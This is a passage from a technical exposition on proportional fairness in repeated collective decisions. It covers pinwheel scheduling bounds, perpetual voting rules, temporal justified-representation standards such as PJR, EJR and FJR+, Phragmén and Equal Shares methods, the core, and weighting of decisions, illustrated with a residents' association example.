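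Hazon and colleagues use the example of groups with shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for which the natural promises are one win in every 2, 3 and 6 decisions. When the smallest group wins, the largest must win the decisions just before and just after, or it would lose two in a row. The middle group then loses three in a row, which breaks its promise. The same argument applies even if the smallest group is promised only one win in every 1,000 decisions, so no third group can be promised a win at any fixed interval once the first two are promised one win in every 2 and 3 decisions, although their shares add up to only 5/6.

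The threshold is exactly 5/6. *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (Kawamura, 2026) proves a 1993 conjecture that a system can keep any set of whole-number promises whose fractions add up to at most 5/6. *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound* (Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues, 2026) extends this to promises that are not whole numbers. A promise of 3.5, for example, means at least one win in every four decisions, two in every seven and three in every eleven.

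A system with any fixed shares can therefore promise each group five sixths of its share. A group with a share of *s* then has *a* = 6/(5*s*), and the fractions 1/*a* add up to 5/6. For the residents, *a* is 2.4 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so C can count on a win in every six weeks.

A sequence can keep these promises and still give each group its exact total. The quota method's sequence, A B A C A B A B A C, keeps all three promises, but C's wins are sometimes six weeks apart. The greedy sequence also keeps them and gives C a win every five weeks, but A sometimes loses two weeks running. No sequence with totals of five, three and two in every ten weeks can give C a win every five weeks and also keep A from losing twice running. If A never loses twice running and wins exactly half the time, it wins every second week. C's wins are then always an even number of weeks apart, and since the average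 gap is five weeks, some gaps must be at least six.

### Perpetual voting

These schedules assume that each group always wants something that nobody else wants. Lackner's perpetual voting model drops this assumption. Every voter submits a new approval ballot for each decision, and an online rule picks one option, taking past ballots and winners into account. Most of the rules weight each voter according to their past wins and losses, then pick the option whose approvers have the largest total weight.

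Lackner judges these rules by three basic conditions:

- *Bounded dry spells*: there is a limit, depending only on the number of voters *n*, on how many decisions in a row any voter can lose.
- *Independence of uncontroversial decisions*: adding a decision in which everyone approves the same single option never changes the outcome of another decision.
- *Simple proportionality*: if each of *n* voters approves one option and casts the same ballot in *n* decisions, every option wins as many times as it has supporters.

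The independence condition is there to stop people from manipulating the results by putting fake decisions on the agenda. The rules differ mainly in how they update the weights:

- *Perpetual PAV* gives each voter a weight of 1/(wins so far + 1). The name comes from Proportional Approval Voting, a rule for electing committees.
- *Perpetual Reset* starts every weight at 1, adds 1 after each loss and returns the weight to 1 after a win.
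- *Perpetual Consensus* also starts every weight at 1. After each decision every voter gains 1, and the winning voters together pay *n*, split equally. Voters whose weight is zero or less neither count nor pay.

In one example, three members of a committee of six always want a film, one a talk, one a workshop and one a walk. The table shows each option's total weight in that order, and ties go to the option listed first.

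| Week | Reset: weights | Winner | Consensus: weights | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | Film | 3, 1, 1, 1 | Film |
| 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | Film | 0, 2, 2, 2 | Talk |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Film | 3, −3, 3, 3 | Film |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | Talk | 0, −2, 4, 4 | Workshop |
| 5 | 6, 1, 5, 5 | Film | 3, −1, −1, 5 | Walk |
| 6 | 3, 2, 6, 6 | Workshop | 6, 0, 0, 0 | Film |

Under Perpetual Reset, the film wins four times before the walker's first win in week 7, so the rule fails simple proportionality. Perpetual Consensus gives the film three wins and everyone else one, and all the weights then return to 1. Perpetual PAV would produce the same totals, with the film winning the first three weeks.

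Perpetual Reset can also favour small groups. When the residents are split into groups A, B and C with 50, 30 and 20 members, it settles into repeating A B A C, so B and C get 25 wins each over 100 weeks.

When ballots never change and each voter approves one option, Perpetual Consensus is equivalent to the greedy rule, as Lackner and Maly show by linking it to the corrected version of Frege's method. A group's total weight is *n* times its deficit, where the deficit includes the group's share of the current decision. With four or more groups, Perpetual Consensus therefore has the same small failures of cumulative quota as the greedy rule.

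### How a winning streak leads to a drought

The easiest rules to explain to voters are those that count only wins, like Perpetual PAV, or only losses, like Perpetual Unit-Cost, which adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and never reduces it. Lackner and Maly (2023) prove in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* that every rule of either kind allows dry spells of unlimited length, and that no rule that counts only losses satisfies simple proportionality. In an earlier paper, they show that no rule of either kind can meet more than one of the three conditions.

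Their proof uses a voter who is easy to please. Suppose that for 20 decisions Ann wants only films, Ben wants only talks, and Cara approves both. Films and talks alternate, so Ann and Ben win ten times each and Cara wins all 20. After that, Ann and Ben both want concerts, and Cara wants walks.

Under Perpetual PAV, Ann and Ben now have a combined weight of 2/11, or about 0.18, and Cara has 1/21, or about 0.05. Their combined weight falls with each concert but takes 31 concerts to reach 1/21, and Cara loses all 31 decisions. If the easy period had lasted for 200 decisions, she would have lost 301. Perpetual Unit-Cost has the same problem. Ann and Ben each have a weight of 11 from ten past losses, while Cara starts at 1 and needs 21 losses to match their combined 22.

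A count of wins is the same whether 20 wins are spread over many years or come in a row, and it doesn't limit how far ahead a voter can get. The longer the streak, the longer the others take to catch up. Even after losing 31 times, Cara has won 20 of 51 decisions, or 39%, which is more than a third. She is still ahead on the running total, and her dry spell evens out the totals. Lackner's Perpetual Quota, which weights each voter by their deficit, also has unbounded dry spells.

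Here, fully making up for past losses conflicts with limiting how long anyone waits for a win. I would favor the limit in Cara's case because her early wins took nothing away from Ann and Ben. The choice is harder when a voter's winning streak made others worse off.

### Rules that limit the wait

Perpetual Reset avoids long droughts by cancelling a voter's whole history at each win. Lackner proves that no voter ever loses 2*n* − 2 decisions in a row under this rule, although 2*n* − 3 losses can happen. The idea of the proof is that a voter's weight is at least *t* at her *t*th loss, so the winners of that decision must have had a total weight of at least *t*, which they then give up. After *t* losses, the other voters have given up at least

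1 + 2 + … + *t* = *t*(*t* + 1)/2,

but they have gained only (*n* − 1)*t*. They can't keep giving up more than they gain, so *t* is at most 2*n* − 3. (Savings from before the dry spell don't help, because a voter gives those up as well at the first win.)

Under Perpetual Consensus, a voter's weight can become negative. However, only voters with positive weight have any deducted, and they never lose more than *n* per decision, so every weight stays above 1 − *n*, however long a winning streak lasts. Because the weights always add up to *n*, this lower bound also limits how much positive weight the other voters can hold. A voter who keeps losing eventually has more than half of the positive weight and decides alone. Lackner proves that this happens within (*n*² + 3*n*)/4 decisions.

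For 100 residents voting weekly, that limit is 2,575 decisions, or nearly 50 years. The limit for Perpetual Reset is 198 decisions, or almost four years. An AI system that makes a hundred decisions a day would reach the first limit in 26 days and the second in two. The quadratic limit may be too pessimistic, since Lackner leaves open whether a limit proportional to *n* would hold.

Lackner also reports that Perpetual Consensus is independent of uncontroversial decisions, reasoning that such a decision leaves every weight unchanged. Under the rule as defined, however, such a decision can change the weights. After week 1 in the committee example, the three film voters have weights of 0 and the others have weights of 2. Suppose everyone now approves a picnic. The film voters gain 1 and lose nothing, because their weights are not positive. The other three gain 1 and lose 2. Everyone is back at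 1, so the film wins the next decision, which the talk would otherwise have won.

A simple change makes Perpetual Consensus meet all three conditions. Whenever there is an option that everyone approves, the rule chooses it and leaves the weights unchanged. The limit on dry spells still holds, because a unanimous decision is a win for everyone and so can't be part of a dry spell.

| Rule | Bounded dry spells | Independence | Simple proportionality |
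|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual PAV | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Unit-Cost | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes, if repaired | Yes |

Because Perpetual PAV fails independence, a unanimous decision can deprive a minority of a win it would otherwise get. Suppose three voters want one option and a fourth wants another. Over four decisions, the fourth voter wins once, which is her proportional share. But if a unanimous decision comes first, everyone's weight drops to 1/2, and the three voters win all four contested decisions.

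A rule by Hazon and colleagues never puts anyone in debt. Before each decision, every voter receives 1/*n* of a unit of credit. The system picks the option whose first-choice supporters have the most credit in total, and collects one unit from them, or everything they have if that is less. Here, a group wins when the system picks at least one member's first choice. If no decision has more than *d* different first choices, where *d* is at least 2, then in *every* stretch of *L* decisions, a group with a share of *s* gets at least *s* × *L* wins, rounded down, minus (*d* − 2).

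With two first choices, each group therefore gets at least its proportional share of wins, rounded down, in any run of weeks. With three, it may get one win less, and the example with promises of 2, 3 and 6 shows that no rule can guarantee more. C is guaranteed at least one win in any ten weeks and 19 in any 100, even if the residents' tastes change. The guarantee also covers a resident who moves in partway through, counting from that day. It weakens as the number of first choices grows, but it is hard to improve on for a system that usually chooses among two or three options.

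### Proportional totals when ballots change

Perpetual PAV still has the advantage that it always gives a group at least its due, rounded down, if each voter approves one option and the ballots never change. Lackner and Maly prove that no other rule that counts only wins does this. On such ballots, Perpetual PAV is the same as Jefferson's method, so it shares that method's bias towards large groups.

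The guarantee fails once other people change their minds, even if the group never does. Suppose four voters want four different things for three weeks, and the first three voters win once each. In week 4, those three agree on an option. Under Perpetual PAV, their combined weight is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the fourth voter's is 1, so she loses again and has no wins in four decisions, although she was due one.

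Lackner and Maly prove that every rule that counts only wins can fail in this way. They consider *closed* groups, whose members always cast identical ballots and never approve anything that an outsider approves. Perpetual Consensus never gives a closed group more than its due rounded up, but it doesn't guarantee the lower limit. A perpetual version of sequential Phragmén, which treats each win as a load shared among its supporters, guarantees the lower limit but not the upper one. When they wrote, it was not known whether any perpetual voting rule could guarantee both.

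### The cost of very short waits

With *n* voters who all want different things, someone must lose at least *n* − 1 decisions in a row. If the voters take turns as dictator, nobody ever loses more than *n* − 1 in a row. With 100 residents and one decision a week, each resident would decide once every 100 weeks.

Lackner and Maly prove that any rule that offers this guarantee can face an unlimited run of decisions in which it must satisfy one voter and reject an option that all the others approve. Suppose all *n* voters want different things for the first *n* decisions, so each of them must win exactly once. In the next decision, the voter who has waited longest disagrees with everyone else, who all want the same thing. That voter has already lost *n* − 1 times in a row, so the rule has to give her the decision. The same situation then arises with the voter who has now waited longest, and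 it can repeat for as long as the agenda continues.

Any limit on how long a group can go without a win will sometimes force a choice like this, but a looser limit need not do so repeatedly. An association that wants to protect individuals from long waits should therefore not aim for the shortest possible limit.

### Limiting the total number of losses

A voter whose losing streaks are limited in length may still lose most of the time. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) ask whether a rule can keep every voter's total number of losses small.

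This is impossible if two people always disagree, because one of them must lose at least half the time. The answer depends on the *conflict number*, *C*. With two options per decision, *C* is the largest number of decisions in which any one pair of voters has no option they both approve. With *k* options, the definition covers every set of up to *k* voters. For the residents, *C* equals the number of decisions, since A and B disagree every week, so the theorem guarantees them nothing. It is more useful for a large population in which any two people rarely disagree.

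For *T* decisions with *k* options each, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that some strategy keeps every voter's losses to about

*T*^(1 − 1/*k*) × *C*^(1/*k*),

apart from logarithmic factors. With two options and a constant *C*, losses grow roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions bring only about ten times as many losses. This growth rate is the best possible. In one example, 200 voters form two halves of 100. In each of 10,000 decisions, one voter from the first half rejects the first option, one from the second half rejects the second, and everybody else accepts both. Every such pair clashes exactly once, yet whatever the system does, someone loses at least 50 times.

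Two obvious rules do much worse. Under majority voting, one person can lose every decision even if no pair clashes more than once, because two new opponents can outvote her each time. More surprisingly, always helping the person who has lost most often also fails. Suppose Ann and Ben clash and Ben loses. In the next decision, Ann accepts both options, Ben wants one, and everyone else wants the other. The rule picks Ben's option, so everyone except Ann and Ben loses. Ann and Ben then accept every option in later decisions, and two of the others take their places. If this pattern repeats, some voters lose half of all the decisions, again with no pair clashing more than once.

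The strategy behind the best bound takes exponential time to compute. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a practical rule, which multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1 after each loss and picks the option that adds least to the total weight. With two options, its guaranteed limit on losses grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of the square root of *T*. But the rule counts only losses, so by Lackner and Maly's theorems it can't guarantee simple proportionality, and once conflicts become frequent, a voter can go any length of time without a win.

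## Guarantees for any group that agrees

Most of the guarantees so far protect single voters or groups named in advance. Named groups suit a parliament, where everyone votes for a party, but residents' alliances change with the subject. Someone who sides with the film lovers about Friday's programme may side with other parents about the playground and with other shift workers about noise.

A system that tracks only the named groups can leave some residents without any wins. Suppose 40 of the 100 residents are newcomers, with 20 counted as members of A, 12 as members of B and 8 as members of C. Each group's majority chooses the item when the group's turn comes, and the newcomers never want what their own group's majority wants. They all want the same item in 30 weeks out of 100, and each wants a different item in the other 70. A, B and C can then have exactly 50, 30 and 20 wins while the newcomers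 have none.

Adding the newcomers to the list of groups would help only if somebody noticed them, and the shares of overlapping groups add up to more than one. Nobody could list every group that might matter, because 100 people form about 10^30 different sets. A guarantee can instead cover every set of voters automatically and grow with the set's size and with how often its members agree.

### What an agreeing group is due

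Bulteau and colleagues adapted guarantees of this kind from committee elections in 2021, and Chandak and colleagues strengthened them. Voters cast approval ballots, and a group *agrees* in a decision if all its members approve at least one common option. Suppose *s* of the *n* voters agree in *k* of the *T* decisions. They make up a fraction α = *s*/*n* of the voters and agree in a fraction β = *k*/*T* of the decisions. Their due is

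⌊α × β × *T*⌋ = ⌊*k* × *s*/*n*⌋ wins,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The newcomers are 40% of the residents and agree in 30% of 100 weeks, so they are due 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12 wins.

The standards differ in what counts as giving a group its due:

- *Justified representation* (JR): if the group is due at least one win, some member approves the outcome of at least one decision.
- *Proportional justified representation* (PJR): the number of decisions whose outcome at least one member approves is no smaller than the group's due. It can be a different member each time.
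- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): at least one member personally approves as many outcomes as the group is due.

EJR implies PJR, which implies JR. Each has a *weak* version that covers only groups that agree in every decision. In an example from *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025), all 100 residents agree in nine decisions and each wants something different in the tenth. No group of two or more agrees in every decision, so the weak versions require nothing. Under PJR, the residents together are due nine wins.

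Chandak and colleagues separate PJR from EJR with four voters and eight decisions.

| Voter | Approves in decisions 1 to 6 | Approves in decisions 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | a, c | a, c |
| 3 | d | e |
| 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 always agree on a, so they are due 8 × 2/4 = 4 wins. Voters 3 and 4 agree on d six times, so they are due 6 × 2/4 = 3. The sequence b b c c d d e f satisfies PJR because voter 1 or voter 2 approves four of the outcomes, and voter 3 or voter 4 approves the other four. But voters 1 and 2 get only two wins each, when choosing a would have given both a win every time. EJR rules out this sequence but allows d d d d a a a a, which gives all four voters four wins.

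PJR alone is a weak guarantee, and even taking turns nearly meets it. If the residents take turns deciding in a fixed order, any 20 of them decide a fifth of the weeks in the long run. *Online Temporal Voting* proves that this method meets PJR except for a shortfall that does not grow with the number of decisions. The shortfall can still be large for an association, since the last 20 residents in the order may have no wins after 80 weeks, when they could be due 16.

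EJR guarantees wins to only one member of each group, which may also seem weak, but no rule could guarantee them to every member. Suppose six residents make three decisions with the same options each time, and Ann shares a different hobby with each of the other five. Each of these pairs is a third of the voters, so it is due one win. Giving both members of every pair a win would take five decisions, one for each hobby, but there are only three.

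EJR also protects more than one member of a group that agrees. Suppose 20 of the 100 residents agree in all of 100 weeks. EJR gives one of them at least 20 wins. The other 19 still agree every week, so one of them must have at least 19 wins, and so on down to the last member, who has at least one. The group's average is at least 10.5 wins, just over half of the 20 it is due.

A more serious limitation is that EJR counts wins on all subjects together. Parents who lose every decision about the playground may have no complaint under EJR, because one of them has won enough film nights. An association that considers this unfair would have to count playground decisions separately.

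### Three rules

Chandak and colleagues adapt three rules from committee elections. The first, *Sequential Phragmén*, is based on a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed for the Swedish parliament in 1894. It treats every decision as one unit of load, which supporters of the chosen option share:

1. Every voter starts with a load of 0.
2. For each option, work out how high its supporters' loads would rise if they took on one more unit, filling up the lowest loads first, as water would. Supporters whose loads are already above the water line take on nothing.
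3. Choose the option with the lowest water line, and update the loads.

In the eight-decision example, options a and d both start with a water line of 1/2. If ties go to a, voters 1 and 2 each take on a load of 1/2. Choosing a again would raise their loads to 1, so d wins the second decision. The two options alternate until decision 7, when voters 3 and 4 stop agreeing. By then, all four voters have a load of 1.5. Option a would raise two voters to 2, while e or f would raise one voter to 2.5, so a wins.

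The rule also corrects the failure of Perpetual PAV in which three voters who had each won once together outvoted a fourth who had never won. Under Sequential Phragmén, a win for the three would raise each of their loads to 4/3, while a win for the fourth voter would raise hers only to 1, so she wins.

The *Method of Equal Shares* uses money:

1. Give every voter a budget of 1, and set the price of each decision at *n*/*T*.
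2. For each option, find the smallest cap on individual payments at which its supporters can cover the price. Anyone with less money than the cap pays all she has left.
3. Choose the option with the lowest cap, and collect the payments.
4. If no option's supporters can afford the price, use another rule, such as Sequential Phragmén, for the remaining decisions.

With four voters and eight decisions, each decision costs 1/2. If ties go to a, voters 1 and 2 pay 1/4 each for the first four decisions and have nothing left. Voters 3 and 4 then buy d together twice, and each buys one more decision alone.

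*Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, needs every ballot before it starts. A voter with *u* wins contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*u*

to the score of a sequence, and the rule chooses the sequence with the highest total. Because each further win adds less, the rule favours voters who have few.

| Rule | Outcomes of decisions 1 to 8 | Wins of voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | PAV score |
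|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | a d a d a d a a | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 8.23 |
| Equal Shares | a a a a d d e f | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 7.83 |
| PAV | d d d d a a a a | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8.33 |

All three sequences satisfy EJR here. PAV can give everyone four wins because its input includes the disagreement between voters 3 and 4 at the end, so it chooses options for them earlier, while they still approve the same one.

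Finding the best PAV sequence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A simpler version starts from any sequence and changes one decision at a time, as long as each change raises the score by at least *n*/*T*². It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Chandak and colleagues prove that both versions satisfy EJR.

### Why Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR

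Sequential Phragmén achieves full PJR in polynomial time and makes its decisions online. Bulteau and colleagues had conjectured that no polynomial-time method could achieve even weak PJR.

Suppose the 40 newcomers, who are due 12 wins, have only 11. Those 11 decisions put at most 11 units of load on them. So whenever all 40 agree, choosing their common option would raise each of them to a load of at most (11 + 1)/40 = 0.3. The rule chooses the option with the lowest water line, so if it chooses a different option, the voters who share that option's load end up at 0.3 or below.

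When the newcomers lose, only the other 60 residents take on load. Over all the decisions in which the newcomers agreed and lost, those 60 can have taken on at most 60 × 0.3 = 18 units. But if the newcomers won at most 11 of the 30 decisions in which they agreed, they lost at least 19, and each loss created one unit. That exceeds the limit of 18, so the newcomers must have won at least 12.

In general, if a group due ℓ wins had fewer, it would leave at least *k* − ℓ + 1 units for the other voters. Those voters have room for at most (*n* − *s*) × ℓ/*s* units, which is never more than *k* − ℓ.

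Because the rule never uses the total number of decisions, its guarantee holds after every decision. For groups such as A, B and C, which never want the same thing, the guarantee implies the lower bound of cumulative quota, as Lackner and Maly had already shown.

The rule does not satisfy even weak EJR. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters whose ballots are the same in all ten decisions. Three approve a and b, four approve a and c, two approve b and c, and one approves only b. The rule alternates between a and b, so the first three voters win every time. The six voters who approve c are due six wins, but each gets only five.

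### What information about the future buys

Equal Shares satisfies weak EJR. Suppose 20 of 100 residents agree in all ten decisions, so the price is 10 and the group is due two wins. Suppose also that no member wins more than once. By the end, at least one member must have less than half a unit left, since otherwise the 20 could still buy their common option. She must have spent more than half a unit on a single win. Just before any member first paid that much, every member had at least half a unit, so the 20 could have bought their common option for half a unit each. The rule would have chosen that cheaper option instead, so some member must win at least twice.

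The argument applies only to a group that always agrees, because its members must be able to pool their money at any time. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, 70 residents want one option and 30 want another in the first seven of ten decisions. In the last three, the 70 still agree, but each of the 30 wants something different. The majority's option is cheaper per person, so the 70 buy the first seven decisions and spend all their money. The 30 still have one unit each, but none of them can pay the price of 10 alone, so no option is affordable. Most ways of completing the sequence then give the last three decisions to the 70 as well. The 30 were due ⌊7 × 0.3⌋ = 2 wins for the seven decisions on which they agreed, but they get none. Sequential Phragmén would have given them two of those seven.

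| Guarantee | Online | Semi-online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJR | Sequential Phragmén | Sequential Phragmén | PAV |
| Weak EJR | Unknown | Equal Shares | PAV |
| EJR | Impossible | Impossible | PAV |

Chandak and colleagues credit Elkind and colleagues with proving that no semi-online rule satisfies EJR. Equal Shares satisfies PJR unless it runs out of affordable options before making every decision, but it can fail EJR even when it doesn't run out. If every voter approves at least one option in every decision, it is not known whether some way of making the remaining decisions could always ensure PJR.

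Sequential Phragmén seems the better default for a long-running system whose users' alliances shift. Few groups will agree on every decision, so the extra protection of weak EJR would seldom apply, while PJR protects groups that agree only some of the time. Sequential Phragmén also doesn't need an end date.

The unknown entry in the table is connected to an older, major open question in committee voting, which is whether any method can satisfy EJR and never remove a member when the committee is enlarged. Chandak and colleagues show that an online rule with weak EJR would provide such a method. One would run the rule repeatedly on the same ballots, removing each winner from the options, and take the first *k* winners as the committee of size *k*. *Online Temporal Voting* still treated the online question as open in March 2026. An online rule with EJR is known for ballots that never change.

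### Why a group cannot claim more

Two of 12 voters are a sixth of the electorate, so their proportional share of six decisions is one win. Because of the factor β, the formula does not guarantee them that win as soon as they agree on anything. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a guarantee can be impossible to meet.

In their example, voters 1 to 4 want x in the first decision, voters 5 to 8 want y and voters 9 to 12 want z. In each of the other five decisions, all 12 want different things. Suppose x wins first. Any two of voters 5 to 8 agreed on y, so at most one of the four may go without a win. At least three must therefore win later. The same holds for voters 9 to 12, so at least six voters need wins in five decisions that can please only one voter each.

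Everyone's claim in this example rests on the same contested decision. In a committee election, by contrast, all seats are interchangeable, so one group's candidate need not displace another's. Multiplying by β prevents a group that agrees only once from claiming a share of the whole series, so two voters who agree once are due ⌊1 × 2/12⌋ = 0 wins.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the group size PJR requires cannot be reduced by any percentage, however small. If groups even 1% smaller could make the same claim, some series of decisions would have no outcome that satisfies every claim. A rule that satisfied these smaller groups' claims whenever possible would have to be offline, because no semi-online rule can always find a suitable sequence when one exists.

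### Groups that agree only in part

EJR can also be strengthened to recognise groups whose members don't all agree at once. Suppose 40 of 100 residents have similar tastes. In 50 weeks out of 100, at least 30 of them agree, though not always the same 30, and all 40 agree in only one of those weeks. Under EJR, the 40 as a group are due ⌊1 × 0.4⌋ = 0, and smaller groups among them may not agree often enough to be due much more.

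Phillips and colleagues propose *EJR+* for such cases. If at least *σ* members agree in each of at least *τ* decisions, the group is entitled to ⌊*σ* × *τ*/*n*⌋ wins, here 30 × 50/100 = 15. EJR+ requires either that at least one member have that many wins or that the system choose an option the whole group approves whenever there is one. They prove that the one-change-at-a-time version of PAV always satisfies EJR+ if its threshold is small enough.

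*Full justified representation* (FJR) also covers compromises in which different members win different decisions. Teh gives an example with three voters, three decisions and two options, a and b. In each decision, a different voter wants a and the other two want b. Choosing a every time gives each voter one win, while choosing b every time gives each voter two. The worse sequence still satisfies EJR, because no pair agrees more than once and the three never all agree.

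FJR rules it out based on what a group could achieve if it controlled its proportional share of the decisions. The group chooses a set of decisions, and its share is the size of that set times *s*/*n*, rounded down. At least one member must have as many wins as the group could secure for every member by controlling that many decisions from the set, even if they were the least favourable ones. The three voters together control all three decisions and could secure two wins each, so at least one of them must have two.

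Phillips and colleagues prove that an outcome with FJR always exists, but their method searches through all possible groups. In September 2026, Teh gave a polynomial-time method for a stronger standard, *FJR+*, which implies both FJR and EJR+. For each decision, a group's count is the largest number of its members who approve the same option. If these counts add up to more than *β* × *n*, at least one member must have *β* wins. Extra conditions cover some cases in which the sum equals *β* × *n*. Suppose the counts for six of ten voters over four decisions are 4, 3, 3 and 2. Their sum is 12, which is more than 10, so at least one of the six must have a win. EJR+ guarantees them nothing, because the largest product of *σ* and *τ* is 3 × 3 = 9.

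Ordinary local search can get stuck in the three-voter example. If every decision goes to a, changing one of them to b gives two voters their second win, worth 1/2 each, and takes away the other voter's only win, worth 1. The score stays the same, so the search stops. Teh fixes this by subtracting from the score a tiny multiple of the smallest number of wins any voter has. The first change now raises the adjusted score because it leaves one voter with no wins. The next two changes raise the PAV score by 5/6 and 2/3, and every voter ends up with two wins. Teh stresses that the subtraction is only meant to escape such ties, not to favor unequal outcomes.

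Like PAV, this method needs all ballots in advance. The proven upper bound on its running time also grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of decisions, so doubling that number can multiply the bound by more than 30.

### The core

An older and more demanding guarantee, the *core*, comes from economics. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could fill its proportional share of the seats with candidates such that every member of the group approves more of them than of the existing committee's members. Any committee in the core also satisfies EJR and FJR. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, prove that every election has such a committee, which had been the field's central open question. GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with them. They also give a polynomial-time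 method for finding a committee in the core.

The rule chooses a committee and a set of payments. Each voter has one unit of money, pays some of it to elected candidates she approves, and keeps a reserve at least as large as her biggest payment. No elected candidate receives more than *n*/*k*, and the supporters of any losing candidate together hold less than *n*/*k* in reserve.

These payments show that no group can do better. Suppose a group proposes its own list, and each member approves more candidates on it than on the committee. Let her repeat her old payment to every elected candidate on the list and offer her whole reserve to every unelected one she approves. Because she approves more candidates on the list, her offers total at least one unit. But each candidate on the list receives at most *n*/*k* in offers, and each unelected one receives less than that, so the group is too small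 to deserve so many seats.

The result does not carry over directly to decisions over time. If a group could choose which decisions to control, the core would sometimes be empty. In the example with 12 voters, whatever the system does, two voters who agreed in the first decision win no decisions, and both would gain by controlling that one. A committee method could also fill several places from one decision and leave another undecided, as Teh points out for committee methods in general. Phillips and colleagues define versions of the core for decisions over time, but the committee theorem does not prove that these always contain an outcome.

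### Ranked ballots

Everything above depends on voters marking which options they accept. When voters rank the options instead, Hazon and colleagues treat the top few on each ballot as approved and require the guarantee to hold wherever the cutoff falls. The cutoff may be the same for all voters and decisions, vary by decision, or vary by both voter and decision.

| Cutoff | PJR | Weak PJR |
|---|---|---|
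| The same for all voters and decisions | Offline only | Semi-online |
| One for each decision | Not always possible | Semi-online |
| One for each voter in each decision | Not always possible | Not always possible |

With approval ballots, PJR is possible online. Leaving the cutoff open, so that the guarantee must hold wherever the cutoff falls, makes EJR impossible even in the simplest case. Suppose one of two voters always ranks a first, b second and c third, and the other always ranks them in reverse. If only first choices count as accepted, each voter is due half the decisions, so a and c must both win at some point. If the top two choices count, both voters always accept b, so EJR requires at least one of them to accept every outcome. But the first voter rejects c and the second rejects a, so neither accepts every outcome if a and c both win.

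When each voter can have a different cutoff, taking turns achieves the smallest possible shortfall from PJR for any given number of voters and decisions. But if each decision has at most three different first choices, a semi-online rule achieves PJR exactly for all individual cutoffs. With four, this can be impossible. The residents usually have three first choices, so the guarantee usually covers them if they set an end date.

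### Checking an outcome

Chandak and colleagues report a result by Elkind and colleagues that checking whether a system's decisions satisfy JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete. A breach is therefore easy to confirm once somebody names the neglected group, but no known method can quickly rule one out in every case. The weak versions are just as hard to check, except for weak JR when every decision has only two options.

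The stronger standards EJR+ and FJR+ are easier to check because they count partial agreement. Adding members to a group never lowers its counts, so for each number of wins, Teh's test for FJR+ needs to examine only the group of everyone with fewer wins.

The sequence b b c c d d e f, which satisfied PJR but not EJR, shows how the test works. Voters 1 and 2 have two wins each, and the other two have three each. The test for three wins therefore applies to voters 1 and 2. They agree in all eight decisions, so their counts add up to 2 × 8 = 16. The sequence fails because 16 is more than 3 × 4 = 12, which means one of them should have had three wins. The outcomes of Sequential Phragmén, Equal Shares and PAV in the same example all pass.

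An outcome that passes the FJR+ test also satisfies EJR and FJR, whichever rule produced it. A failed test identifies a neglected group and the number of wins that one of its members should have had, but the outcome may still satisfy EJR, because FJR+ is stricter.

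## What counts as a win, and how the count can be manipulated

The guarantees so far mostly count decisions as if they were all equally important. Suppose the residents' system makes 100 decisions by the greedy rule. Every tenth decision, starting with the first, concerns the building (the roof, the lift, the rents), and the other 90 concern the weekly programme. The greedy sequence repeats every ten decisions and always begins with A, so A wins all ten decisions about the building. If each of these matters as much as ten programme items, the totals are:

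| Group | Decisions won | Building decisions won | Weight due | Weight won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 95 | 140 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 57 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 38 | 20 |

Cumulative quota holds after every decision, yet A has 74% of the weight and C has less than 11%. This can happen without anyone cheating if the important decisions recur on the same cycle that the rule follows in assigning wins.

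### Weights, reported values and storable votes

One remedy is to add up the weights of decisions instead of counting the decisions, as Liu and Reis do. In this example, A could have five building decisions and 45 programme items, B three and 27, and C two and 18. Every group would then get exactly the share it is due.

A weight expresses how much a decision matters overall, whereas a group's share can reflect how much more the decision matters to that group than to others. The system needs someone to supply both numbers. If the chair sets the weights, the chair can label the decisions that A wins as minor. If the groups report their own weights, they have a reason to exaggerate. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) points out that voters gain by claiming that every issue is of paramount importance.

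In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer (2017) describe a method in which the simplest form of exaggeration has no effect. Everyone reports a number for each option, and the system tries to maximize *long-run Nash welfare*, the product of each person's total utility over the whole series of decisions. If someone doubles all her numbers, every possible product doubles too, so the choice stays the same. When the residents' groups always disagree and all decisions are equally valuable, the product is highest when A, B and C get 50, 30 and 20 wins in 100.

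The method gives a different result from a count of wins when people care about different things. Suppose two groups of equal size make ten decisions. One group values each win at 1. The other values nine decisions about film nights at 1 each and one about late concerts at 11. If the second group wins only the concert decision, the groups' totals are 9 and 11, and their product is 99. If it also wins a film night, the product falls to 8 × 12 = 96. The method therefore gives the second group one of the ten decisions, while a count would give it five, but that decision is worth 11 of the 20 points the group could have received.

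Maximizing the product over the whole series can give everyone more than maximizing it separately in each decision. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, worth 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1 to the first and second person respectively. Maximizing the product in each decision always selects the third option, which gives each person 1. Alternating between the first two gives each person an average of 1.5.

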